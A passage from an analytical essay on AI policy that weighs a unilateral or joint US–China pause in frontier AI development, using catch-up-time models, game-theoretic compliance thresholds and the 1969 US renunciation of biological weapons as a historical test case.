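Most estimates put China six to nine months behind the United States in AI. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index, on which Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which runs its own tests, found in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the most advanced models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, roughly matches GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

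More recent estimates are similar. In November, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months.

Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). This is compatible with a lag of months, because many tests have become too easy to separate the best models, and a model that is months behind can score almost as well. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 91% on a test of graduate-level science questions, against 93% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On CAISI's own unpublished test, which requires models to rewrite software in another programming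 language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. A lag in months is more useful than a difference in scores for estimating catch-up time.

The lag also varies by field. GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind in cybersecurity, where it matched a model from February. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and claimed that it was comparable to the best American models, including Claude Fable (Chris McGuire, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Council on Foreign Relations). But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the most recent leading models at cyberattack. A government worried about one kind of misuse should use the lag for the relevant ability rather than the average.

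Nearly all these comparisons use models that companies have released or let others test. But a company's best model may be one that only its own staff use, and that is the model that matters for loss of control. The true gap between countries could be wider or narrower than the comparisons suggest, depending on which country's unreleased models are further ahead of its released ones.

America's advantage in computing power is much larger than its lead in months. In May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's current share at about 11%, measured by the electricity its chips use, and assumes that it will reach 15% by 2031. According to Wang, the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China. Using Epoch AI's figures, a US pause has a participation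 share of about 0.75, three times that of one laboratory in the running example.

These figures suggest that 12 months is too long an estimate of the catch-up time. The follower in the calibrated model does only as much research of its own as the leader could do with 1.7% of its computing power. China has about a seventh of America's, or 14%. The speed of research in the model rises with the square root of computing power, so a seventh would give China about 38% of the American speed instead of 13%. Gan recalculates the catch-up time for followers that are equally far behind but do more of their own research:

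| Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Share of its progress from copying | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 81% | 12 months |
| 27% | 61% | 9.1 months |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 71% | none | 6 months |
| 100% | none | 4.4 months |

At 38%, the catch-up time would be about eight months, assuming Chinese laboratories use their chips as efficiently as American ones and devote a similar share of them to research. If the United States planned to pause alone for 12 months, it would then lose the lead about four months before the pause ended.

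### Open weights and longer leads

A pause in the United States would not stop Chinese companies from publishing their models. Luong (2026) reports in *Two Loops* that most Chinese laboratories release their models' weights and charge far less than foreign competitors for their most advanced products. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. Luong finds that releasing weights helps Chinese laboratories work close to the leading edge despite their shortage of chips.

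A lone pause would have a limited effect on misuse. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been only about four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's index. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, never refused when CAISI had it develop working attacks on software. If American companies stopped at today's level, Chinese open-weight models could reach that level within a year, making possible the misuse that American safeguards had been preventing. The pause would still help if governments used the time to strengthen their defences, for example by fixing vulnerable software.

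The United States can try to lengthen its lead instead of only using it up. Export controls on chips slow the follower's own research, and better security slows copying, whether by theft or by distillation. In the formula, cutting the follower's own research by a small percentage lengthens the catch-up time by that percentage of the current lead. Cutting copying by the same percentage lengthens it by that percentage of the difference between the catch-up time and the lead. With a 12-month catch-up time and a six-month lead, cutting either by 10% adds about 0.6 months to the catch-up time.

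Larger cuts in the full simulation give the leader a little more time:

| Measure against the follower | Catch-up time | Chance of catastrophe after the longest possible lone pause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 29% |
| Halve the growth of its research capacity | 13.3 months | 24% |
| Cut the speed of its own research by a quarter | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Halve the rate of copying | 14.9 months | 18% |

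Copying matters most here because the scenario assumes that the follower makes most of its progress by copying. If China is doing more of its own research than this, chip controls become more valuable. Ahmed links the possible nine-month lag to both export controls and a crackdown on distillation, so it is hard to tell how much each has contributed. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly at cyberattack. If so, copying may transfer some abilities better than others, and a single value for δ is too simple.

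None of these measures adds more than three months in the model, even though halving the rate of copying would be a remarkable achievement. Gan doesn't account for their cost or consider whether they are feasible. They might also make China less willing to agree to a joint pause, and a few extra months wouldn't make up for that if the danger requires a delay of years.

### The case against pausing alone

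Many American opponents of a lone pause fear Chinese dominance more than an accident. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out their argument before criticising it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best people at every kind of intellectual work.) The argument has four premises:

1. AGI could arrive soon.
2. Whoever controls it first could overpower everyone else.
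3. A nation's security and prosperity therefore depend on who gets it first.
4. Other countries are racing to build it or soon will be.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 forecast reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington, wrote that the free world's survival would be at stake in such a race. An essay published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz described Chinese dominance of AI as the greatest risk of all. Anyone who accepts the four premises will consider losing the lead very harmful, perhaps as harmful as the catastrophe itself. In that case, no realistic probability of catastrophe would justify pausing alone for longer than the lead lasts.

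Someone with no particular fear of China could also object that by pausing too early, a country may use up its lead before its systems become really dangerous. The simulations don't test a pause at today's level, because they begin only once AI can automate machine-learning engineering. In the slower scenario, the best lone pause starts about 15 months after that point.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing isn't in anyone's interest, even the winner's. A country that hurries is more likely to lose control of what it builds, and its rivals might start a war to stop it from finishing. They also doubt that winning would bring complete domination. They concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that one country's racing makes the other more likely to race.

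Their reply is a stronger argument against racing than for pausing. A government could refuse to race, spend heavily on safety and seek an agreement while its companies kept developing AI at a moderate speed. To justify a complete stop, it would need a reason to think stopping achieves more than slowing down.

### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

The AI Futures Project offers such a reason. The immediate pause that Lifland wants would gain time and show China that the United States was serious about negotiating an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down.

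On this view, pausing alone is a way to reach a joint pause. Lifland thinks the American lead is far too short for the many years of slowdown he considers necessary. He reads Amodei as implying that the United States could probably make the risk very small by slowing down domestically. A domestic slowdown could provide much of the time needed if safety research requires only an extra year or two, but a lead of six to nine months can't provide five or ten years, even if the follower slows down too.

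The formula gives a rough estimate of how much of its lead the United States would lose if talks failed. Suppose the United States paused for six months, China carried on, and the talks then collapsed. If copying accounted for four fifths of China's progress, the American lead would fall from six months to just under two. The lead would recover after the United States resumed work, because China gains less from copying when it is close behind. Half of the loss would be regained in about five months. If China relied entirely on its own research, the United States would lose its whole lead, and nothing in the model would restore it.

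The people most worried about Chinese copying have the least reason to fear a short pause, if they are right about how much China depends on copying. A longer pause is riskier on any assumption. The United States would have to decide within roughly eight to 12 months whether the talks had failed, and Chinese negotiators could see that deadline too.

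## Predicting from incentives whether rivals will comply

If both countries agreed to pause, each would still have to keep its word. The defection probability, d, has so far been an invented figure. Game theorists try to predict compliance from incentives. They ask whether a country would gain by cheating on a rival that complies, and what it would do if it expected the rival to cheat.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

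People who think countries would break any promise to slow AI usually describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Each cell of the table gives country A's payoff first, then country B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| A races | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if B holds back, and 5 instead of 3 if B races. The same is true of B, so both race and get 5, although both would get 6 by holding back. Promises don't help, because A gains by breaking its promise even when it is sure that B will keep its own. An agreement could hold only if cheating carried a penalty.

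In a trust game, also known as a stag hunt, racing against a rival that holds back is worse than holding back too:

| Trust game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| A races | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

If A expects B to hold back, A prefers to hold back too and get 6 instead of 5. If A expects B to race, A prefers to race and get 3 instead of 1. Joint restraint and a race are therefore both stable, meaning neither country gains by changing course alone. The two countries can keep a promise to hold back without any penalty for breaking it, but only while each believes the other will keep it too.

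AI company leaders have described their own preferences in roughly these terms. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. When an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, if he would advocate a pause that every competitor joined, he said "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

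Both tables come from one model, with only the harm from the added danger changed. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that exactly one of two countries develops AGI first. Each chooses a normal pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety, and if either accelerates, both suffer the harm. In the tables, the winner gets 10 and the other country 2. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 75%, so before subtracting the harm, its expected payoff rises by a quarter of the difference of 8, which is 2. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the harm to each country is below 2, as in the table that sets it at 1, and a trust game when it is above 2, as in the table that sets it at 3.

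We can use the same numbers to work out how much a country must trust its rival. Holding back leaves it better off by the harm from the danger minus 2 if the rival complies, and worse off by 2 if the rival races. It should therefore hold back only if it thinks the chance that the rival will comply is greater than 2 divided by the harm. That threshold is 67% when the harm is 3 but only 20% when the harm is 10, so an agreement can withstand more suspicion when the danger is greater.

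For the danger to encourage compliance, though, it has to make racing alone less attractive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which the payoff is 4 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 2 for a race by both and 0 for holding back alone. Lowering the payoff from a race by both to 1, to reflect its danger, still leaves a prisoner's dilemma. Racing stops being each side's best choice regardless of what the other does only when they also lower the payoff from racing alone to 3, on the grounds that finishing first may not bring domination. A warning that a two-sided race could end in war therefore doesn't by itself give a country a reason to keep its promise to a rival that has stopped.

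In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind the usual case for an American race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, then a race increases the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the systems and of damage to liberal democracy. They conclude that the situation is a trust game and that cooperation is achievable. But racing is also stable in a trust game, so their conclusion depends on the two governments finding a way to reassure each other.

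### How likely a catastrophe must be for a promise to hold

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first formal model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team in the model decides how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner's level of safety determines the chance of disaster. Teams take greater risks when they are more hostile to one another and when they know more about one another's progress. Later models differ mainly in allowing a catastrophe to be much worse than losing the race.

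*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, calculates the probability of catastrophe at which one game turns into the other. If both sides pause, nothing is built and each gets zero. A country that builds alone either wins or causes a catastrophe. If the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, building alone is worse than pausing once the probability of catastrophe exceeds 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The harm from losing to the rival does not affect these thresholds, because a country cannot lose to a rival that has paused, but it does affect how much reassurance the country needs before it pauses too.

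Roussel and colleagues assume, more realistically, that a pause only delays superintelligence, so one of the two states still gets it first. Winning safely is worth 1, and with the full winner's advantage, coming second is worth nothing. Winning carries a 15% risk of catastrophe for a state that races and none for one that pauses. The parameter σ measures how unpredictable the contest is. At σ = 0.1, a state that races while an equally capable rival pauses wins 82% of the time.

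Suppose the rival pauses. If the state also pauses, it has a 50% chance of a safe win, which is worth 0.5. If it races, it gets 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × loss), where the loss is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be. The two payoffs are equal when the loss is 1.6. If the loss is greater than that, the state should keep to a mutual pause.

If the rival races, pausing is worthwhile only if the loss from a catastrophe exceeds 8.9. Pausing cuts the state's chance of winning from 50% to 18%, but lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%, because the rival usually wins. In the break-even calculation, f is 0.18 for pausing alone and 1 for pausing jointly.

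These thresholds are sizes of loss at a fixed risk. The paper's formulas can be rearranged to give the risk at a fixed loss, although Roussel and colleagues do not do this themselves. It requires one change. They set B, the speed advantage from racing, equal to the risk divided by σ, so a less risky race is automatically a slower one. On that assumption, a state that put the loss at 10 would keep a mutual pause however small the risk, since the temptation to race would shrink along with it. To isolate the effect of risk, hold B at 1.5, its value in their example, and set the loss at 10:

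- if the rival pauses: risk = 0.5 × (1 − e^(−B)) / (loss + 1) = 0.39 / 11 = 3.5%
- if the rival races: risk / (1 − risk) = 0.5 × (e^B − 1) / (loss + 1) = 1.74 / 11, so risk = 13.7%

When the probability of catastrophe is below 3.5%, two equal states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 3.5% and 13.7%, they are in a trust game. Above 13.7%, each should pause whatever the other does. The 0.5 in both formulas is each state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. Changing it gives the thresholds for a leader and a follower.

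| Case, with B = 1.5 | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, loss of 1 | 19% | 47% |
| Equal states, loss of 10 | 3.5% | 13.7% |
| Equal states, loss of 100 | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Leader with an 88% chance of winning, loss of 10 | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| Follower with a 12% chance of winning, loss of 10 | 6.2% | 22% |

The follower has more reason to cheat than the leader, because it has little chance of overtaking the leader unless the leader pauses. When the risk is between 3.6% and 6.2%, the leader should pause whatever the follower does, and the follower should race to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion. Above 6.2%, the follower also does better by pausing. An American government estimating d for a pause with China should therefore focus mainly on China's incentives.

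A credible plan to share the benefits of superintelligence would make cheating less tempting. If the loser of the race could expect half the value of winning, the follower's threshold for keeping a mutual pause would drop from 6.2% to 3.1%. However, a follower might reasonably doubt that a victorious leader would carry out the plan.

### Rivals that can respond

In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state chooses only once. Real developers can speed up when they see a rival do so, and the prospect of that response may deter cheating. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, g, which is slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays level with safety research, but once it moves ahead, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.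 Pacing means advancing only as fast as safety research does.

A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. Which behaviour is stable depends on the hazard from racing:

| Hazard | Example with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 | What is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g) × (α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
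| Above (1 − g) × α | Above 1 | Only pacing |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that both firms get when they both race. If the hazard is smaller than that, they would rather race even if they could make a binding agreement to slow down. The upper cutoff is what a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival races. If the hazard exceeds that, a firm does better by slowing down even without its rival's cooperation.

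At moderate hazard, the firms are in something like a trust game. In an example with a hazard of 0.9, two firms that are level with each other earn 16% more if both pace than if both race. But a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races would lose 1.5% of its value by pacing until the rival caught up. That small loss is enough to keep a profit-maximising firm racing.

In this model, a disaster costs the firms only their future profits. Even if they trust each other completely, they may therefore race at a level of risk that a government counting everyone's losses would not accept.

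Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. If a rival sees a firm's new model only when it is released, the firm can race in secret until then and build a lead that it keeps after the rival finds out. When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the delay before the rival finds out. Between the cutoffs, pacing holds only if the delay is short enough, provided the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can hold however long the delay. With the example's profit figures and a constant hazard, the formula implies that raising the hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest tolerable delay about seven times as long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the delay.

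This is compatible with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's finding that teams take more risks when they know more about their rivals, because the teams in their model choose once and cannot react. A team that learns it is slightly behind can catch up only by cutting corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond when a rival accelerates, so information about rivals helps with deterrence.

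Abraham and colleagues also study repeated choices, in which each country threatens to accelerate permanently if the other ever accelerates. The threat works only while there is time left to carry it out, because the race ends when someone develops AGI. For example, we can add income to the prisoner's dilemma above for each round without AGI: 1 each if both countries hold back, 0.8 each if both accelerate, and 1.2 for a country that accelerates alone. By their formula, the threat then keeps both countries from accelerating only if the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below 50%. An agreement that has held for years could therefore fail just before the most dangerous systems arrive, if both countries can tell that those systems are close.

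### The defection probability depends on the danger

The break-even formula treats p and d as separate inputs, but a country that thinks AI is more dangerous has less to gain from breaking a pause. The table shows how much this matters in the running example. It uses the two thresholds for equal states to split the rival's possible risk estimates into three ranges, and assigns an invented defection probability to each.

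| Rival's estimate of the risk | Assumed d | Break-even probability for a joint restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.5% | 0.9 | 20% |
| 3.5% to 13.7% | 0.3 | 3.6% |
| Above 13.7% | 0.05 | 2.2% |

A government that puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% should reject an agreement with a rival that puts it at 2%, but accept the same agreement if the rival puts it at 5%. If both governments have the same estimate, they should reject the agreement at 3% and accept it at 5%. New evidence of danger that convinces both governments strengthens the case for an agreement because it raises their estimates of the probability of catastrophe (p) and lowers the probability that the rival will cheat (d). Evidence that convinces only one government raises that government's p but doesn't make its rival less likely to cheat.

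It would be inconsistent to say that AI is obviously very dangerous and that China will certainly cheat, without explaining why China's leaders would miss the danger or cheat despite it. For example, they might have seen different evidence, think their own engineers are more careful, or fear American dominance more than extinction. Supporters of a treaty make the opposite mistake if they take their own alarm as evidence that a rival will comply.

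Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which eventually drew more than 30,000 signatures, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI poses risks to humanity. They also cite the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023 and the safety institutes that governments founded afterwards. These examples are better evidence of concern among researchers and the Western public than of what leaders in Washington and Beijing believe. American policy has also moved the other way since then. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which they also cite.

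*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Xi has warned about loss of control and urged coordination on safety. But a leader who wanted the United States to slow down would have reason to say this even if he didn't believe it. Chinese spending on safety research, or limits on China's own laboratories, would be stronger evidence, because China would have to give something up. The record of past treaties is a separate check on d that doesn't require guessing what leaders believe.

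### Weak points in the models

*Racing to the Precipice* allows for any number of teams, but the other models have only two players. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) argues more pessimistically that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma under certain payoff conditions, and that more players can make it worse. Adding players makes cheating more tempting if the gain from cheating stays the same while each player bears only its share of a fixed total harm. Those assumptions fit a polluted lake better than human extinction, in which each country would lose everything however many others there were.

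Adding parties still makes trust harder. In the trust game above, a country needs to be 67% sure that its rival will comply. Suppose one cheat is enough to ruin the agreement, and the country thinks each other party has an independent 90% chance of complying. It would join an agreement with one rival but not with four, because the chance that all four comply is 66%. An agreement between the United States and China that left rules for smaller developers until later might therefore be easier to keep, though it would cover less of the danger.

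The models also assume rational players. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh relax this assumption by letting each firm suspect that its rival will never stop. With one set of their illustrative values, two rational firms race until disaster strikes if each thinks there is less than a 9% chance that the other is rational. Between 9% and 17%, they may either stop at once or race until disaster strikes. Above 17%, racing until disaster strikes is no longer a stable outcome.

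Such a low level of trust is enough because that race is extremely dangerous. If the model's unit of time is a year, disaster strikes after an average of one year of racing. Lowering the hazard by 40% raises the trust needed to rule out an endless race from 17% to 38%. As in the simpler models, the required trust depends on the danger, but no government could measure the chance that a rival is irrational to within a few percentage points.

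States may also behave inconsistently without being irrational. Roussel and colleagues note that an American government has to think about the next presidential election as well as the national interest. A president who fears a catastrophe in ten years might still break a pause that is putting people out of work this year, and a successor might not share the fear. Any estimate of how likely a state is to break a ten-year agreement should include the chance that a government with different beliefs comes to power.

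Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and perceive the same risks. This is perhaps their most doubtful assumption, given how widely experts disagree about AI. Suppose A rates the danger at 3 and B rates it at 1. A sees a trust game and would keep a promise if its rival did too. B sees a prisoner's dilemma and will race whatever A does. If A knows this, it will race too, because it prefers a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 1. The less worried country therefore decides the outcome for both. Even if B came to share A's estimate, A could not safely hold back until it knew that B had changed its mind.

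## Estimating whether others will follow an example: the 1969 renunciation of biological weapons

In a trust game, somebody may have to go first and hope that others follow. In the running example, even a 10% chance of being copied halves the break-even probability for the lone laboratory, so that chance deserves a careful estimate, and it is easy to overestimate.

The follow-on probability, q, is roughly the chance that the others hold back if one party does so first, minus the chance that they would have held back anyway. If those chances are 30% and 20%, q is 10% and the threshold is 20%. The usual mistake is to credit the first mover with restraint that others would have shown anyway. Using 30% for q would give a threshold of 9%, and a party might then stop when stopping was not worthwhile.

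A laboratory that already has an estimate of p can ask how likely imitation would have to be. In the example, the expected cost of going first is 2 − q, and the expected share of risk removed is 0.05 + 0.45q. Setting the cost equal to the benefit gives:

q needed = (2 − 5p) / (1 + 45p)

| Catastrophe probability | Chance of imitation needed to justify going first |
|---|---|
| 5% | 54% |
| 10% | 27% |
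| 20% | 10% |
| 30% | 3% |
| 40% | none |

Evidence about q has to come from cases in which somebody went first. Governments have seldom given up a whole class of weapons without asking for anything in return, but the United States did so in 1969, and historians now know a good deal about how the Soviet Union responded.

### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

The United States had been developing biological weapons since the Second World War. In the spring of 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for an immediate review of the programme, and national security adviser Henry Kissinger recommended that President Richard Nixon order one (Office of the Historian, *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*). The programme was becoming an embarrassment. A nerve-gas test in Utah had apparently killed thousands of sheep the year before, and critics at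 home and abroad were attacking the American use of herbicides in Vietnam.

The review took more than six months and drew on the State and Defense Departments, the intelligence agencies and outside scientists. It found no compelling military advantage in biological weapons. A germ attack takes days to work, depends on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side. The United States could also deter such attacks with nuclear weapons, and Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled the president saying privately that he would respond to a germ attack with a nuclear strike.

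American planners also feared that poorer countries would adopt biological weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb". Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* argues that secret American field trials had shown that these weapons could kill huge numbers of people, and that Nixon wanted to persuade other countries that biological weapons were not worth the effort. If so, he was trying to influence countries that did not yet have them at least as much as he was trying to influence the Soviet Union.

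On 25 November 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would give up all biological weapons, both lethal and incapacitating, and limit its research to defences such as immunisation. The Defense Department would recommend how to dispose of the existing stocks. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) also backed a British draft treaty against biological weapons and hoped that "other nations will follow suit", but he did not make any of the American steps depend on whether they did.

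The announcement left a gap for toxins, which are poisons that living things produce, such as the one that causes botulism. Because toxins do not multiply or spread from person to person, the army could have classed them as chemicals, which the United States was keeping, and gone on making them in the same plants. In February 1970 Nixon gave up toxin weapons too, including any that chemists could make without bacteria. If he had kept them, foreign governments would have had good reason to doubt that the plants had changed their work. Even so, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) kept a small stock of shellfish toxin against the president's orders, as a Senate committee revealed in 1975.

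The Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to keep some offensive capability, but the United States gave up very little by renouncing biological weapons. It still had its nuclear and chemical weapons, and it saved the expense of weapons it had little use for. A laboratory that stops training its best models is in a very different position. Suppose stopping cost the laboratory in the example only 0.6, whether or not anyone followed, and p was 10%. Stopping alone would bring a benefit of 0.5, so a 2% chance of imitation would make up the difference, compared with 27% at the original costs. If stopping cost less than 0.5, the laboratory wouldn't need any followers.

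The United States was probably in that last position in 1969. Nixon's decision may therefore have been right even if q was close to zero, and its success for the United States is not evidence that q was high.

### The British treaty

Britain had given up its own biological weapons before the United States did, and in the summer of 1969 it submitted a draft ban to the disarmament conference in Geneva. Only Canada had supported the draft by the day of Nixon's announcement. The Soviet Union opposed it because earlier negotiations had always treated chemical and biological weapons together. Moscow changed its position in 1971, and by early August the *New York Times* was reporting a joint American-Soviet draft, according to the chronology in CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention*. The two governments and many others signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972,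 and it took effect in March 1975.

Nixon deserves some of the credit for the treaty. A ban that the United States rejected would have had little value, and he could hardly have urged others to destroy weapons that he was keeping. But Britain proposed the treaty, and Nixon could have endorsed it while keeping the American stocks until other countries agreed to destroy theirs. It is hard to say how much the treaty owed to American support and how much to the United States disarming first.

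The treaty was also easy to sign for a state that intended to cheat. The British draft had banned research and provided for on-site inspection, but the American-Soviet text dropped both provisions. Nixon had said in his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969) that he would seek to include the necessary safeguards. He had also promised that the country would not be open to surprise, since its intelligence agencies would keep watching what others did. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Federation of American Scientists), a summary of the standard history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas (2012), describes 1970s intelligence on this subject as meagre and often of dubious value.

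### What the Soviet Union did

The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the treaty, according to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Scientists in the programme, which dated from 1928, were now to use genetic engineering to make germs deadlier, hardier and more resistant to antibiotics.

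The expanded programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, many of them under Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. Seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if a major war seemed likely. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them. Its bombers could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, so the likely targets were Europe and China. America's allies were therefore in more danger than America, and a first mover that counts only its own losses would overlook the danger to its allies.

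In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The truth about the Soviet biological weapons programme began to reach Western governments in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes Kremlin papers that show what followed. On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors delivered a formal protest. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a misleading account of the programme. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, worked from talking points that included the sentence "We have no biological weapons."

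President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and had continued until that March. He promised to abolish it, but the officials who had run it kept their jobs. In August the British and American foreign ministers told their Russian counterpart that they were still worried, in a private letter that The Spectator (1993) obtained. A month later Russia agreed to open its military laboratories to visitors, but talks on arranging the visits collapsed in 1996. Under Vladimir Putin the government has gone back to saying that the Soviet Union never had an offensive programme.

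An estimate of q made in 1975 would have counted the Soviet signature as a success. It took 17 more years to establish that the Soviet Union, the most important country to persuade, had not followed the example at all. Estimates of q from the historical record are therefore probably too high, since some of the other apparent successes may also be secret failures. It is safer to count a success only when a country has stopped the activity, rather than when it signs a treaty.

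### Did American conduct affect the Soviet decision?

The people who made the decision have never explained it, and the papers from the time remain secret. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reconstructs the decision mainly from interviews with scientists who worked in the programme and from studies of Soviet military planning.

Most of the motives he finds had nothing to do with Nixon. Soviet biology was far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist with access to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wanted money to catch up, and he knew the party would pay for a weapon more readily than for medicines. The armed forces usually copied new Western technology, and they saw themselves as weaker than the United States and in danger of war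 with China. The idea's supporters already had an institutional base in the existing programme, could use civilian industry as cover, and had a good chance of keeping the work secret.

All these motives would have existed if the United States had kept its weapons, and the case for expansion would have been stronger. So the renunciation is unlikely to have provoked the expansion. But it did make a secret weapon somewhat more attractive, because Soviet planners hoped to surprise an enemy that did not know what it had to defend against.

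The one way the example could have worked was through a group within the Soviet Defence Ministry. In the late 1960s this group thought the programme was achieving nothing and that nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Zilinskas suggests that the American decision may have strengthened that view. But Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the programme, probably told his colleagues that the Americans had lied and had simply moved the work to private companies and universities. Military intelligence, which routinely exaggerated American strength, would have been happy to support him.

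The United States had let journalists watch it destroy its stocks. In August 1972 it also let a Soviet delegation led by the health minister tour its former weapons laboratories, though the minister complained that the visit was superficial. None of this could disprove Smirnov's claim, since work could have continued in buildings the visitors did not see. Soviet weapons scientists later recalled briefings in which the KGB, the security service, told them that the Americans still had a programme. The heads of the intelligence services must have known this was false, but the rest of the system had no way to check, and Brezhnev left military questions largely to the military.

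Meanwhile, American agencies were supporting Smirnov's story. From 1965 the FBI and the army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969 they used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of the year. By then the Soviet debate had been going on for months.

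Historians disagree about how much harm the deception did, and Leitenberg partly disagrees with his own earlier work. His book with Zilinskas called the deception "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced Soviet suspicions. Bangor Daily News' *Book details soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes the book as saying that the deception may have led to the huge growth of the Soviet anthrax programme. Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that, after interviewing former Soviet officials and scientists, he had concluded that it did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. He noted that Soviet intelligence never found a site where the supposed American work was going on, and that the party documents he had obtained never mention the deception. The documents are weak evidence because they date from 1986 and later. Still, Zilinskas's list of six factors behind the decision does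 not include the deception, and the motives he lists seem sufficient to explain the decision.

For the Soviet Union, q was probably low from the start, and the deception probably lowered it further by contradicting the one argument that might have helped the programme's opponents in Moscow. For poorer countries q may have been higher, but it is hard to measure. Many joined the treaty, though most had never wanted such weapons, and Iraq built them in the 1980s anyway. Tucker (2002), in *A Farewell to Germs*, describes both intended and unintended consequences of the renunciation.

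### Three other first moves

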